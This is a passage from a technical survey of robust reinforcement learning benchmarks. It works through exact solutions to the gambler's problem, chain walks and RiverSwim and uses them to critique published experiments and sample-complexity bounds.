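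Wang and colleagues prove that the result on false solutions extends to any undiscounted task that gives its reward only at the end, provided that every state offers some action that is certain not to end the task. In all such tasks, a sufficiently large constant solves the Bellman equation. A task in which a robot is rewarded for reaching a goal and can stand still without penalty meets both conditions, no matter how smooth its true value function is.

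## Robust learning tested on the gambler's problem

So far the designer has known the nominal coin. Since 2021 researchers have also used the gambler's problem to test robust algorithms that must estimate the coin from samples. Later papers trace the set-up to Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), who study offline learning in *Finite-Sample Regret Bound for Distributionally Robust Offline Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. An offline learner receives a fixed record of decisions made under some other policy and cannot experiment further. They prove that with n data points the learned policy falls short of the best robust policy by an amount of order 1/√n, so halving the shortfall takes four times as much data.

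Xu and colleagues also credit them with observing that, if the training coin is below 1/2, the optimal policies win about as often as the gambler wins a single flip. This is exact for one bet from half the target, and it also holds on average over a random starting balance. Let I be the average chance of winning under maximum stakes over all starting fractions of the target. The two formulas for F in the previous section give a contribution of pI/2 from starts in the lower half and p/2 + qI/2 from starts in the upper half. The total is p/2 + I/2, and setting it equal to I gives I = p. The plot of a maximum-stakes policy's average win rate against the test coin's chance of winning is therefore a straight diagonal line.

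### What the robust policy gains and gives up

Panaganti and Kalathil trained on a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads and a target of $100. They used a radius of 0.2 for the chi-square uncertainty set and 0.4 for the total variation set, and estimated the nominal model from 100, 500 or 3,000 samples for each combination of capital and stake. They then varied the probability of heads and played 1,000 games at each setting. As heads became less likely, the ordinary policy's success rate fell sharply, while the robust policy's fell gradually. With more samples, the learned policies closely followed the exact robust policy.

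The exact solution predicts this result. Both radii are well past the critical values for a coin of 0.6, which are 0.042 and 0.1, so the robust policy stakes the maximum. With no discounting and a starting balance drawn evenly from $1 to $99, the two policies win this often:

| Coin at test time | $1 bets (ordinary policy) | Maximum bets (robust policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.55 | 95% | 55% |
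| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 5% | 45% |
| 0.40 | 2% | 40% |

Panaganti and Kalathil describe the robust policy as consistently better when the coin changes, but the exact figures support this only when the probability of heads is below 1/2. If that probability falls from 0.6 to 0.55, which is also a model error, the ordinary policy still wins 40 percentage points more often. The robust policy wins 38 points more often than the ordinary one at 0.4 and 38 points less often at 0.6, so the choice between them depends on how likely the designer thinks a losing coin is. A discount factor would reduce the contrast somewhat, because it makes the ordinary gambler place larger bets.

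### Sample bounds and the samples actually used

The theory in these papers concerns how many samples guarantee a nearly optimal robust policy. In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, ρ the radius and ε the permitted shortfall. The effective horizon h is 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. The table omits constants and logarithms. The later bounds for total variation and chi-square come from a comparison in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Wang, Zou and Wang, 2024) and may not cover every radius. The later KL bound comes from *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022).

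| Distance | Panaganti and Kalathil | Later bound |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | S²A h⁴ / ε² | SA h³ / ε² |
| Chi-square | ρ S²A h⁴ / ε² | SA h⁴ / ε² |
| KL | S²A h⁴ eʰ / (ρ²ε²) | SA h⁴ / (P ρ²ε²) |
| None (ordinary learning) | – | SA h³ / ε² |

P is the smallest positive probability that the nominal model gives to any next state under the best robust policy. In the gambler's problem with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, P is 0.4, so a factor of 1/P = 2.5 replaces one that grows exponentially with the horizon. Panaganti and Kalathil had wondered whether robustness under total variation really required the extra factor of S. The later bounds show that the factor came from the proof.

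Xu and colleagues removed the same factor for games of fixed length. The factor arises when an algorithm uses the same samples in every round of value iteration. Its current value estimates then depend on those samples, so the proof must cover every value function that could have arisen, and the number of such functions grows quickly with the number of states. Xu and colleagues instead work backwards from the last bet and draw new samples for each step. The values computed for later steps are then independent of the current step's samples, so the estimate has to be accurate for only one value function.

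Even the improved bounds are far higher than the number of samples the experiments needed. Xu and colleagues set the target at $50 and allowed at most 50 bets. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence under total variation, their theorem requires about 140 billion samples for every combination of capital, stake and step, but they ran the algorithm with 100 to 5,000. The gap is so large partly because the theorem allows a reward of 1 at every step, and hence values of up to 50, whereas no value in the gambler's problem exceeds 1.

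The sample counts are also a poor guide to how hard the problem is. There are 625 combinations of capital and non-zero stake, so over 50 steps the algorithm makes 31,250 separate estimates of the same coin's probability of heads. With 100 samples each, these estimates have a typical error of about 0.05. Someone who knew there was only one coin could pool the 3.1 million flips and reduce the error to about 0.0003.

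Estimating the probability of heads separately for each stake also introduces a bias. A gambler with $25 has 25 possible stakes. If the true probability is 0.60 and each estimate uses 100 samples, the highest of the 25 estimates averages about 0.70. The algorithm picks the stake that looks best, so it tends to pick one whose probability of heads it has overestimated. With 5,000 samples per stake, the highest estimate averages only about 0.614.

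### Why the nominal coin decides the outcome

Xu and colleagues also kept the radius at 0.2 and varied the nominal coin's probability of winning. They compared three sets based on the distances already described with a fourth based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. When the nominal probability was below 1/2, the ordinary and robust methods found equally good policies. At 0.6, the ordinary policy changed, but all four robust policies kept the strategy that suits a losing coin, which the paper calls conservative. At 0.7, the robust policies differed depending on the distance used, and when the probability was far above 1/2, all four agreed with the ordinary policy.

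Most of this comes from the lowest probability of heads that each set allows. Suppose for now that total variation can only reweight winning and losing. A radius of 0.2 then lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.5. For chi-square, the distance between two probabilities p and p° is (p − p°)² / (p°(1 − p°)), so the lowest probability is 0.7 − √(0.2 × 0.21), or 0.495. For KL, the lowest probability solves p log(p/0.7) + (1−p) log((1−p)/0.3) = 0.2, which gives 0.394.

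| Nominal coin | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.381 | 0.287 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.394 |
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.621 | 0.517 |
| Nominal coin at which the lowest is exactly 1/2 | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.787 |

At a nominal heads probability of 0.6, every uncertainty set includes probabilities well below 1/2, and at 0.8 none includes any below 1/2. At 0.7, maximum stakes are clearly best under the KL set and only just best under the chi-square set, while all stakes are equally good under the total variation set. The experiment therefore does not show that one distance is more cautious than another in general, because a radius of 0.2 represents a different amount of uncertainty in each.

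A nominal heads probability of 0.7 is also awkward for testing a learner, because the chi-square policy changes at 0.704. An estimate from 1,000 samples has a typical error of 0.014, so about four estimates in ten would fall above 0.704 and make small bets look right. Two runs of the same algorithm could therefore produce different policies by chance.

Xu and colleagues say that when the chance of winning each bet is above 1/2, the unique ordinary optimum is to bet $1 each time. That is correct if the gambler can play for as long as she likes, but this experiment limits her to 50 bets. If she starts with $25, needs $50 and has a 0.6 chance of winning each bet, $1 bets give her about a 2% chance of reaching the target, $5 bets about 85%, and a single $25 bet 60%. The ordinary optimum in this experiment must therefore include bets larger than $1.

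The change still occurs at 1/2 under the time limit, because the earlier argument about the total amount staked holds for every policy that is sure to finish in time.

### A bet that can lead straight to ruin

When total variation is defined over all states, as in both papers, the worst case can also turn wins into immediate ruin. If the nominal win probability is p and the radius ρ is at most p, a bet in this worst case wins with probability p − ρ, loses the stake as usual with probability 1 − p, and ruins the gambler immediately with probability ρ.

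This is the same as playing with a coin that wins with probability (p − ρ)/(1 − ρ) in a game that ends in ruin with probability ρ at every bet. The survival probability, 1 − ρ, acts as a discount factor. With a nominal win probability of p = 0.7 and a radius of ρ = 0.2, the coin wins with probability 0.625, which still favours the gambler, but she survives each bet with probability at most 0.8. Starting from half the target, a single maximum bet succeeds 50% of the time in this worst case, while repeated bets of a tenth of the target succeed about 9% of the time. Because each bet risks ruin, the gambler should bet everything at once even though the coin favours her.

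The two versions of total variation lead to opposite betting strategies when the nominal probability of heads is high. At a nominal probability of 0.9, the set that only reweights has a lowest probability of heads of 0.7, so small bets are best. In the set as printed, one maximum bet from half the target still wins 70% of the time. If a plan needs at least two bets, the gambler has to survive both, which happens at most 64% of the time, so the single bet is best.

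Xu and colleagues report that with a coin far above 1/2, the total variation policy matched the ordinary one. This is consistent with the set that only reweights the bet's two outcomes, but it conflicts with the set they define. The worst-case formula they recommend for implementation includes the lowest value anywhere in the table, which for the gambler is the value of being broke. Their program may have used the minimum over the bet's two outcomes instead, but the cause can't be determined from the published behaviour. Panaganti and Kalathil's experiment doesn't help distinguish the two sets, because with a radius of 0.4 and a coin of 0.6, maximum stakes are optimal under both.

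The Wasserstein set introduces a third kind of adversary. If distance is measured in dollars and the simplest form of the measure is used, a radius of ρ lets the adversary reduce the gambler's expected capital by up to ρ dollars at every bet, like a fixed fee that doesn't depend on her stake. With a 0.6 chance of winning, a bet gains an average of 20 cents per dollar staked, so a radius of 0.2 cancels the whole advantage of a $1 bet but only a fifth of the advantage of a $5 bet. Xu and colleagues trained Wasserstein policies at radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Policies trained with a small radius behaved much like the ordinary one, while those trained with larger radii won more often when the chance of winning each test bet was 1/2 or less, as expected if a larger radius acts like a higher fee.

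### Pessimism when data are scarce

One remedy for the tendency to choose overestimated stakes is to trust an estimate less when it rests on few samples. Shi and Chi build this into robust value iteration by subtracting a penalty from the estimated value of each action. The penalty shrinks as the number of samples grows and is largest for actions that never appear in the data. This pessimism guards against misjudging the training coin. It is separate from robustness to a change in the coin after training, which the uncertainty set provides.

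Their test used a KL set, a target of $50, at most 100 bets and a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads. The baseline was robust value iteration without the penalty, as in Panaganti and Kalathil. With a radius of 0.1 and 100 samples for each combination of capital, stake and step, the pessimistic version came closer to the robust optimum from every starting balance, averaged over ten repetitions. Both versions improved as the number of samples rose to 5,000, but the pessimistic one needed fewer samples to reach the same quality.

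The gambler's problem favours this method, though. The algorithm applies a penalty at each bet, so plans with more bets are penalised more. At a radius of 0.1, the lowest possible probability of heads is 0.378, and the correct policy is to finish in as few bets as possible. The penalty therefore pushes the learner towards the correct policy even if it does nothing to correct the estimates. A fairer comparison would use a radius below 0.02, where the probability of heads stays above 1/2 and the penalty pushes the learner away from the correct policy. Shi and Chi do train a pessimistic policy at a radius of 0.01, but they compare it with the ordinary optimum, which shows the effect of the radius but not of the penalty.

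Shi and Chi's penalty for discounted problems would be about 100 even with 5,000 samples, if its leading constant is set to 1 and the effective horizon is 100 steps. Since no value in the gambler's problem exceeds 1, every estimate would drop to zero and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing between stakes. A useful penalty on this problem has to be thousands of times smaller, so the experiment supports using a penalty more than it supports the size given in the proof.

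In another test they varied the number of states from 25 to 250 and kept the sample size at 300. The pessimistic version remained ahead, and the shortfall grew roughly in proportion to the number of states. Their bound barely grows with the number of states when the number of samples per state and action is fixed. The results don't contradict the bound, which is loose enough for the measured shortfall to grow a great deal beneath it, but they don't confirm its dependence on the number of states either.

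All these tests gave every stake the same number of samples. Real records cover some actions well and others hardly at all, which is the main reason for pessimism in offline learning. Shi and Chi therefore also trained on complete games in which the gambler chose her stakes at random. Such games often end early, which leaves few records of the later steps. The pessimistic version again did better, especially when trained on few games.

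Policies were trained on 1,000 samples using uncertainty sets of radius 0.01 and 0.2, then tested for robustness over 3,000 games at each test probability of heads from 0.25 to 0.75. The lowest probabilities of heads in the two sets are 0.53 and 0.29, respectively. The larger radius produced a policy further from the ordinary, non-robust optimal policy. The non-robust policy did much worse than both robust policies when the probability of heads was below about 1/2.

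### Learning by playing and planning by search

Two studies from 2025 drop the assumption that samples are available for every stake. In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) let the learner play complete games under the nominal coin and choose its own bets. Their algorithm, RVI-f, adds a bonus to rarely tried actions so that it explores them. They measure robust regret, the gap between the best robust value and that of the policy in use, summed over all games.

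Experiments on the gambler's problem compared the chi-square and KL versions of RVI-f with ORBIT, an earlier robust online method, and UCB-VI, a standard online method that ignores model error. Averaged over ten runs at each of two game lengths, RVI-f had lower regret than UCB-VI, and the gap was larger for the longer game. RVI-f also needed fewer games than either baseline to reach a given accuracy.

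The comparison with UCB-VI is hard to interpret because Ghosh and colleagues report that every algorithm's regret grew more slowly than the number of games. If the nominal coin is favourable and the uncertainty set includes probabilities below 1/2, an ordinary learner eventually settles on small bets, which are wrong in the worst case. It then adds about the same regret in every game, so its total regret must grow in proportion to the number of games. Slower growth suggests that the ordinary and robust policies were nearly equivalent in this set-up, or that the runs ended before UCB-VI had settled. In either case, much of the measured advantage over UCB-VI may come from faster exploration.

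Their guarantees also differ greatly between the two distances. For chi-square, the upper bound on regret matches, up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. For KL, the upper bound on the number of samples contains a factor of exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps. This factor is about 10⁸⁷ for a game of ten bets.

Ghosh and colleagues leave out total variation because it can add outcomes, so the worst case may depend on a state that the learner almost never visits in training. Earlier online work avoided this difficulty by assuming that some state has a value of zero. The gambler's problem meets that condition because the worst place to land is always bankruptcy, whose value of zero needs no learning. An online method for total variation could therefore succeed here and still fail on a problem where the learner has rarely visited the dangerous states.

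Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) develop a robust version of Monte-Carlo tree search in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*. Monte-Carlo tree search simulates many possible continuations from the current state and spends more simulations on the promising ones. The robust version replaces the average over next states with the worst case over an uncertainty set. They prove that the error in the estimated value at the starting state shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations, which is the same rate as for ordinary search.

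The gambler starts with 5 units and needs 10. Planning used coins with a heads probability of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, along with 2,000 simulations, a discount factor of 0.99 and an uncertainty set of radius 0.5. Each experiment ran with 100 random seeds. The baseline was the same kind of search without an uncertainty set. When the coin in play differed from the planning coin, success rates varied less for the total variation, chi-square and Wasserstein versions than for the baseline.

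The paper's explanation of this result reverses the two strategies. Dam and colleagues write that the ordinary planner makes an aggressive single bet when the planning coin is 1/2 or more, and that the robust planners preserve capital with small bets. By the exact solution, 1-unit bets from 5 units win 88% of the time at a coin of 0.6 and 12% at 0.4, while a single bet wins 60% and 40%. Small bets remain better at 0.6 after discounting, with a value of 0.74 against 0.59. If the ordinary planner does well at 0.6 and collapses below 1/2, it must be making small bets. A single bet cannot collapse in that way, because it wins exactly as often as the coin, and below 1/2 no policy does better. Xu and colleagues use "conservative" for the opposite behaviour, so the two papers are better compared by bet size than by that label.

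A further experiment varied the Wasserstein radius from 0.1 to 0.9 with a planning coin of 0.6. Small radii did better when the coin in play was 0.6 or higher, large radii did better below that, and a radius of 0.5 was a compromise. The fee described above could explain this, again if distance is counted in units of capital. In the worst case, a bet has a positive expected gain only if its stake is more than five times the radius. At radii of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the smallest such stakes are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units. As the radius grows, the gambler moves gradually from small bets to a single large one, without the sudden change that a worse coin produces.

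With a total variation radius of 0.5 and a planning model in which heads has probability 0.4, the worst case can reduce the probability of heads to zero. Every policy then has a robust value of zero, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them. The robust objective therefore cannot explain any results the total variation version achieved in this setting.

### What one coin can test

Xu and colleagues say their experiments mainly serve to check the theory on a tabular problem. The problem is well suited to checking convergence because a program can compute the exact robust optimum. It can also be used to check the rate, since an error that falls like 1/√N should shrink by a factor of about seven between 100 and 5,000 samples. Xu and colleagues found a decline of that kind for all four sets. However, they divided each curve by its own largest value, so the plot shows how quickly the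 errors fell but doesn't show which sets had larger errors.

Success on the robust objective is weaker evidence, because a gambler with no data on the coin can match the exact robust policy by always staking the maximum. This rule is optimal in both of Panaganti and Kalathil's settings, in Xu and colleagues' test at a heads probability of 0.6 with the three distances that act on the coin, and in Shi and Chi's comparison at a radius of 0.1. None of these studies reports it as a baseline. The usual baseline, a non-robust policy trained on a favourable coin, is certain to do badly once the test coin's heads probability is far enough below 1/2.

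Varying the coin's probability of heads at test time is a better check of robustness in the gambler's problem than a similar test would be in other problems. When the uncertainty set only reweights the outcomes, the worst case for the best policy is the same coin for every capital and stake, so a sweep over coins will include it. If the worst case differed between states, a sweep over a single parameter could miss the harmful combination and make a fragile policy look robust.

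The same feature lets a method pass the test by solving the ordinary problem with a pessimistic probability of winning. This shortcut would not work if the probability depended on the gambler's capital, with a separate unknown value at each level, and the table would still be small enough to solve exactly.

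## Chain walks with a chance of slipping

In a chain walk, the large reward lies many moves from the start, all in the same direction, whereas a gambler with half her target can reach the reward in one bet. A smaller reward is available near the start, and each move has some chance of slipping. Researchers first used these walks to test whether a learner finds the distant reward, and later to test robust and constrained methods.

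### Five states and two rewards

*A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) compares six learners on a five-state chain taken from earlier work by Dearden, Friedman and Russell. In each state the learner chooses to go forward or back. A forward move leads to the next state and gives no reward, except in state 5, where the learner stays put and receives a reward of 10. A backward move leads to state 1 from any state and gives a reward of 2. With probability 0.2, the learner slips and makes the opposite move.

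Let δ be the slip probability. A learner that always chooses forward collects 10 whenever its last five moves have all gone forward, and 2 whenever it slips. Its average reward per step is therefore

10(1−δ)⁵ + 2δ

At δ = 0.2 this is 3.677 per step, or 3,677 per 1,000 steps, the optimum that Strens gives. A learner that always chooses back earns 2(1−δ) + 10δ⁵ per step, or 1,603 per 1,000 steps at δ = 0.2.

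Strens recorded the reward in phases of 1,000 steps and averaged his own results over 256 runs. He took the results for the second, third and fourth learners in the table from Dearden and colleagues, who did not report phase 8.

| Learner | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with occasional random moves | 1,594 | 1,597 | 1,602 |
| Q-learning that favours better-looking moves at random | 1,606 | 1,623 | – |
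| Q-learning with interval estimates | 2,344 | 2,557 | – |
| Bayesian Q-learning that weighs the value of information | 1,697 | 2,417 | – |
| Estimated model with a rule for trying rare actions | 2,855 | 3,450 | 3,635 |
| Strens's Bayesian method | 3,158 | 3,611 | 3,643 |

The first row's score of 1,602 is almost exactly what the exact solution gives for always going back, so this version of Q-learning had settled on the nearby reward in practically every run. Such a learner collects the reward of 10 only after five slips in a row, about once in 3,125 steps. Its learning rate was never above 0.02, so each time this happened, its estimate moved by at most 2% of the difference between the old estimate and the update target.

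Strens's method avoids this by following one policy until the next return to state 1. To choose the policy, it draws a model at random from a probability distribution over all the models that could explain its experience, then solves that model. Keeping to one policy helps on a chain because reaching state 5 takes four forward moves in a row. A learner that picks a direction at random on every step needs 30 steps on average, while one that keeps choosing forward needs about 7. By phase 8 the method was within 1% of the optimum, although its score still included the reward lost to exploring.

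### The slip at which turning back pays

In a robust version of the chain, the designer believes that the slip is 0.2 but wants a policy that holds up if it is higher. The useful quantity is h, the extra future reward from standing in state 2 instead of state 1. For a learner that always chooses forward, one step from state 1 pays 2δ on average and gains h with probability 1−δ. In the long run this must equal the average reward per step:

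2δ + (1−δ)h = 10(1−δ)⁵ + 2δ

So h = 10(1−δ)⁴. Going back from state 1 gives a reward of 2 and leaves the learner in state 1. Going forward is therefore better when h > 2, which holds when δ is below about 0.331.

Beyond that point, the best action changes only in state 1. A learner already in state 2, perhaps after a slip, is closer to the large reward and should keep moving towards it, up to a slip probability of about 0.49. The new policy earns 1 + 5(1−δ)⁴ per step.

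| Slip | Always forward | Back in state 1, forward elsewhere | Always back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.10 | 4.28 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 | 3.68 | 3.05 | 1.60 |
| 0.331 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| 0.4 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.30 |

A robust method can therefore differ from an ordinary one only if its uncertainty set includes a slip probability of 0.331. From a nominal slip probability of 0.2, that takes a KL radius of about 0.047, a chi-square radius of 0.108, or a total variation radius of 0.131 if the set can only reweight the two normal outcomes. With a slightly larger radius, the robust policy loses 0.63 per step if the nominal model is correct and gains almost nothing in the worst case. Even at a slip probability of 0.4, it gains only 0.07. On the gambler's problem, too, a robust policy near the critical radius loses much more under the nominal model than it gains in the worst case.

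These figures assume one unknown slip for the whole chain. With a rectangular set, the worst-case slip can differ for each state and action. At a KL radius of 0.047, the slip can be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.33. If the learner chooses forward, slipping hurts it, so the worst case is the highest slip. If it chooses back, slipping carries it towards the large reward, so the worst case is the lowest slip. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same separation in a proof, where the robust value of a randomised policy is the average of two worst cases, one for each action.

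This freedom does not make the optimal robust policy perform any worse. That policy uses one action per state, and the intended result is always better than a slip. Its worst case is the highest slip probability in every state, so an ordinary solver that assumes this probability finds the policy, provided the probability is below one half.

For other policies, letting the slip probability differ between states affects the worst-case reward. With a radius of 0.105, which allows slip probabilities from 0.04 to 0.40, a learner that always chooses forward has a worst-case reward of 1.58 per step if the whole chain shares one slip probability, and 1.50 if each state has its own. In the worst case with separate probabilities, the learner rarely slips in state 1, where a slip would give a reward of 2, and slips as often as possible everywhere else.

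The way a program assigns rewards affects when its policy changes. In Strens's chain, the reward depends on the move that happens, so a higher chance of slipping also brings more rewards of 2. The robust Bellman equation given earlier attaches the reward to the chosen action instead. A program that averages the rewards at the nominal slip probability of 0.2, and then varies only the next-state probabilities, changes its policy at a slip probability of about 0.36, which corresponds to a KL radius of 0.069. Two correct programs could therefore return different policies at a radius of 0.06.

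### Forty nodes and a utility

For constrained problems, Sun and colleagues use a longer chain with 40 nodes. Moving left gives a reward of 1 and no utility. Moving right gives a utility of 2 and no reward, but reaching the last node gives a bonus reward of 10. The walker slips in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. The uncertainty set uses KL distance with a radius of 0.15, which allows any slip probability from 0 to about 0.30. The utility value must be at least 6.

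At first sight the constraint opposes the reward, since left pays one and right pays the other. Whether it really does depends on how much the bonus is worth from the start. The description leaves several details open, including the discount factor γ for this experiment, so the following calculation needs four assumptions:

- The walker starts at the first node.
- The reward of 1 and the utility of 2 depend on the direction chosen, even if the walker slips.
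- A move past either end leaves the walker in place.
- The bonus is paid for every step that begins on the last node.

Always going left is then worth 1/(1−γ). A walker that always goes right advances 1−2δ nodes per step on average, so it needs about 49 steps to cover the 39 moves at a slip probability of 0.10 and about 95 at 0.30. After it arrives, slips still push it off the last node, so it spends about 89% of its steps there at the lower slip probability and 58% at the higher one. The bonus is therefore worth an average of 8.9 or 5.8 per step.

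Going right is better if the delayed bonus is worth more than an immediate reward of 1 per step. This requires roughly 8.9 × γ⁴⁹ > 1 in the nominal model, or γ above 0.956, and 5.8 × γ⁹⁵ > 1 in the worst case, or γ above 0.982. An exact calculation, which allows for the variation in arrival times, gives thresholds of 0.955 and 0.980.

| Discount factor | Always left | Always right, slip 0.10 | Always right, slip 0.30 |
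|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 69 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 547 | 232 |

Always going right has a utility value of 2/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.98 and far above the threshold of 6. The constraint binds on a robust learner only when the discount factor is between 2/3 and 0.980. Below 2/3, no policy reaches a utility value of 6. Above 0.980, the same action is best for both reward and utility even in the worst case, which would explain why even the unconstrained robust method met the threshold in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

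Even there it is a weak test of robustness, because the designer could ignore model uncertainty and get nearly the same answer. At γ = 0.9 the bonus is too distant to matter. The best constrained policy chooses right with probability 0.3 at every node, which gives a reward of about 7 and a utility value of exactly 6. The slip has no noticeable effect on either figure, because both signals depend on the chosen direction.

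When γ is between 0.955 and 0.980, the constraint binds for a robust learner but not for an ordinary one. The ordinary learner goes right to get the bonus, which already satisfies the constraint. The robust learner assigns a lower probability to arriving in time, so it would go left if it were unconstrained. An experiment at γ = 0.97 would therefore show whether an algorithm handles the interaction between robustness and the constraint, while one at γ = 0.99 would not.

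The answer depends on the assumptions. If the signals follow the actual move instead of the chosen one, the nominal limit falls only slightly, to 0.951. If the walker can collect the bonus only once, going right is never worthwhile, because the walker gives up about 49 rewards of 1 for a single reward of 10. The constraint then binds at every discount factor above 2/3.

The choice of uncertainty set matters just as much. A 2022 paper on robust constrained learning by Wang and colleagues used the same chain with a bonus of 40 and a contamination set, under which the next state can be anything with some small probability (0.2 and 0.3 in their experiments). In the worst case, each such disruption sends the walker back to the first node. At 0.2, the chance of 39 steps in a row without a disruption is about 1 in 6,000, so the bonus adds less than 0.01 per step on average. A robust learner that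 maximizes only reward therefore goes left from the start at any discount factor, and any positive utility threshold would bind. The KL set never allows such jumps, because the nominal model gives them zero probability.

### RiverSwim

RiverSwim is the most common chain in work on online learning. Papers usually cite Strehl and Littman for it, and their work on it includes *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (2008). *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (2020) describes the usual form, in which a swimmer starts at the left end of a row of states. Swimming left, with the current, always works. Swimming right usually leaves the swimmer in the same place, sometimes moves it forward and occasionally carries it back. The first state offers a small reward and the last a large one.

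The problem is hard for its size. That paper used only three to five states and episodes of four steps per state, yet most of the algorithms it tested had barely learned a good policy after 100,000 episodes.

The name "RiverSwim" is used for chains with quite different transition probabilities, so a result on it means little without them. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a 20-state version in which a swimmer heading right advances with probability 0.2, stays with probability 0.3 and drifts back with probability 0.5. Starting from the left end, the swimmer would need about 200 million steps on average to reach the right end. The experiment makes sense only because the swimmer starts in a random state, and therefore sometimes near the goal.

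RiverSwim can also test whether a solver handles a worst case that varies by state, which the gambler's problem and the two chains above cannot. Their moves have only two possible outcomes, so the worst-case probabilities are the same in every state. A move in RiverSwim can have three outcomes, and how the worst case splits the extra probability between staying and drifting back depends on the values of the states they lead to. Suppose a swimmer advances with probability 0.3, stays with probability 0.6 and drifts back with probability 0.1, and the KL radius is 0.05. On a six-state river with the large reward at the far end, the worst case lowers the chance of advancing to about 0.16 in the first state. In the fourth state it lowers that chance to only 0.18, but raises the chance of drifting back from 0.10 to 0.17. An ordinary solver that uses the same pessimistic probabilities in every state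 would get these values wrong.

### When caution prevents exploration

Robustness and exploration conflict on a chain. A learner that has never reached the far end has little data about the way there. If it plans for the worst case wherever it lacks data, it has no incentive to explore.

*Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) shows this on rivers with 6 and 10 states. Its learners keep a distribution over possible models, as Strens's does, but judge a policy by a chosen quantile of its values under these models. A lower quantile makes the learner more cautious. On the six-state river, the learner using the 0.1 quantile stayed near the first state and earned little more than the small reward of 0.005 available there. On the ten-state river, all three learners with a fixed quantile stayed near the start and effectively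 stopped learning, so their regret grew by about the same amount on every step.

A learner that adjusted its quantile over time did better and spent more time near the right end. It also had lower regret on both rivers than a modern form of posterior sampling, the approach that Strens used. The failure of the fixed-quantile learners is evidence against applying the same degree of caution from the first step of learning, but not against robust planning, since a robust planner with a good nominal model has nothing to explore.

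### A river with costs

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) tests on a constrained version of RiverSwim with six islands, where the swimmer pays a cost for each step according to the island it occupies. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, use it too and list the following values:

| Island | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
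|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.9 |

The paper's text describes the first island as the safest and says that costs rise steadily from there, but by these numbers the third island is the safest. Away from the ends, a swimmer heading in either direction moves the chosen way with probability 0.3 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, so the river also has no fixed current. Getting from the first island to the last takes only about 23 steps on average, so exploration is much easier than in the usual version.

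This design tests constraints better than the 40-node chain does. The large reward and the large cost are on the same island, so they conflict at any discount factor that makes the journey worthwhile. A swimmer that always heads right earns a reward of about 0.69 and incurs a cost of about 0.62 per step in the long run.

The worst river for reward carries the swimmer away from the sixth island, while the worst river for cost carries the swimmer towards it. No single river does both, but a robust constrained policy has to satisfy the cost limit in the second river and is judged on its reward in the first.

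Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm, RCVI, tracks the remaining cost budget and lets the policy depend on it. They prove that under model uncertainty a policy based on the current state alone can fall short of the optimum, even with a rectangular uncertainty set. On the river they used KL radii of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and compared RCVI with two methods that improve a policy in small steps. RCVI settled after about 50 iterations and stayed within the budget throughout. The other two started over budget and took nearly 500 iterations to get within it. In the main experiment, at a radius of 0.05, all three eventually reached the same reward value.

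Ganguly and Ghosh take the faster convergence as evidence that RCVI needs fewer samples, but the methods do different work in each iteration. RCVI solves a small linear program for every combination of island and remaining budget, while the other methods update the policy once. Comparing the number of samples or the computing time would be fairer.

The cost budget is also hard to interpret. It is set to 4, with a horizon of 1,000 steps, but even the lowest-cost policy incurs a cost of about 0.05 per step in the nominal model, or about 52 over that horizon. The budget therefore cannot apply to a plain sum of costs over 1,000 steps. The experiment is evidence of which method became safe first, by the paper's own measure, but it is weaker evidence of how strict the constraint was.

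### How slips add up with distance

The effect of a slip depends on where it leaves the walker. On the 40-node chain, a slip moves the walker back one node, so raising the slip probability from 0.10 to 0.30 roughly doubles the journey, from 49 steps to 95. If every slip sent the walker back to the start, as in Strens's chain, the same 39 moves would take about 600 steps at a slip probability of 0.10 and about 3 million at 0.30.

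The critical slip in Strens's chain falls quickly as the chain grows. With n states, going forward from the start is best while 10(1−δ)ⁿ⁻¹ is above 2, so the critical slip is 0.331 for 5 states, 0.164 for 10 and 0.040 for 40. A small model error that is harmless on a short chain can therefore reverse the best policy on a long one, and a tester can measure this effect by changing only the length.

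Chains combine three difficulties (delayed reward, exploration and slip), and a low score does not show which one caused it. The tester can remove them one at a time. Giving the learner the true model removes exploration, and any remaining loss comes from planning. Then setting the slip to zero leaves only the delay, and raising the discount factor makes the delay matter less.

A chain has only one route to the reward, so the walker cannot take a longer path to avoid a dangerous place. It can recover from any slip because it can always set out again.

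## The Frozen Lake grid

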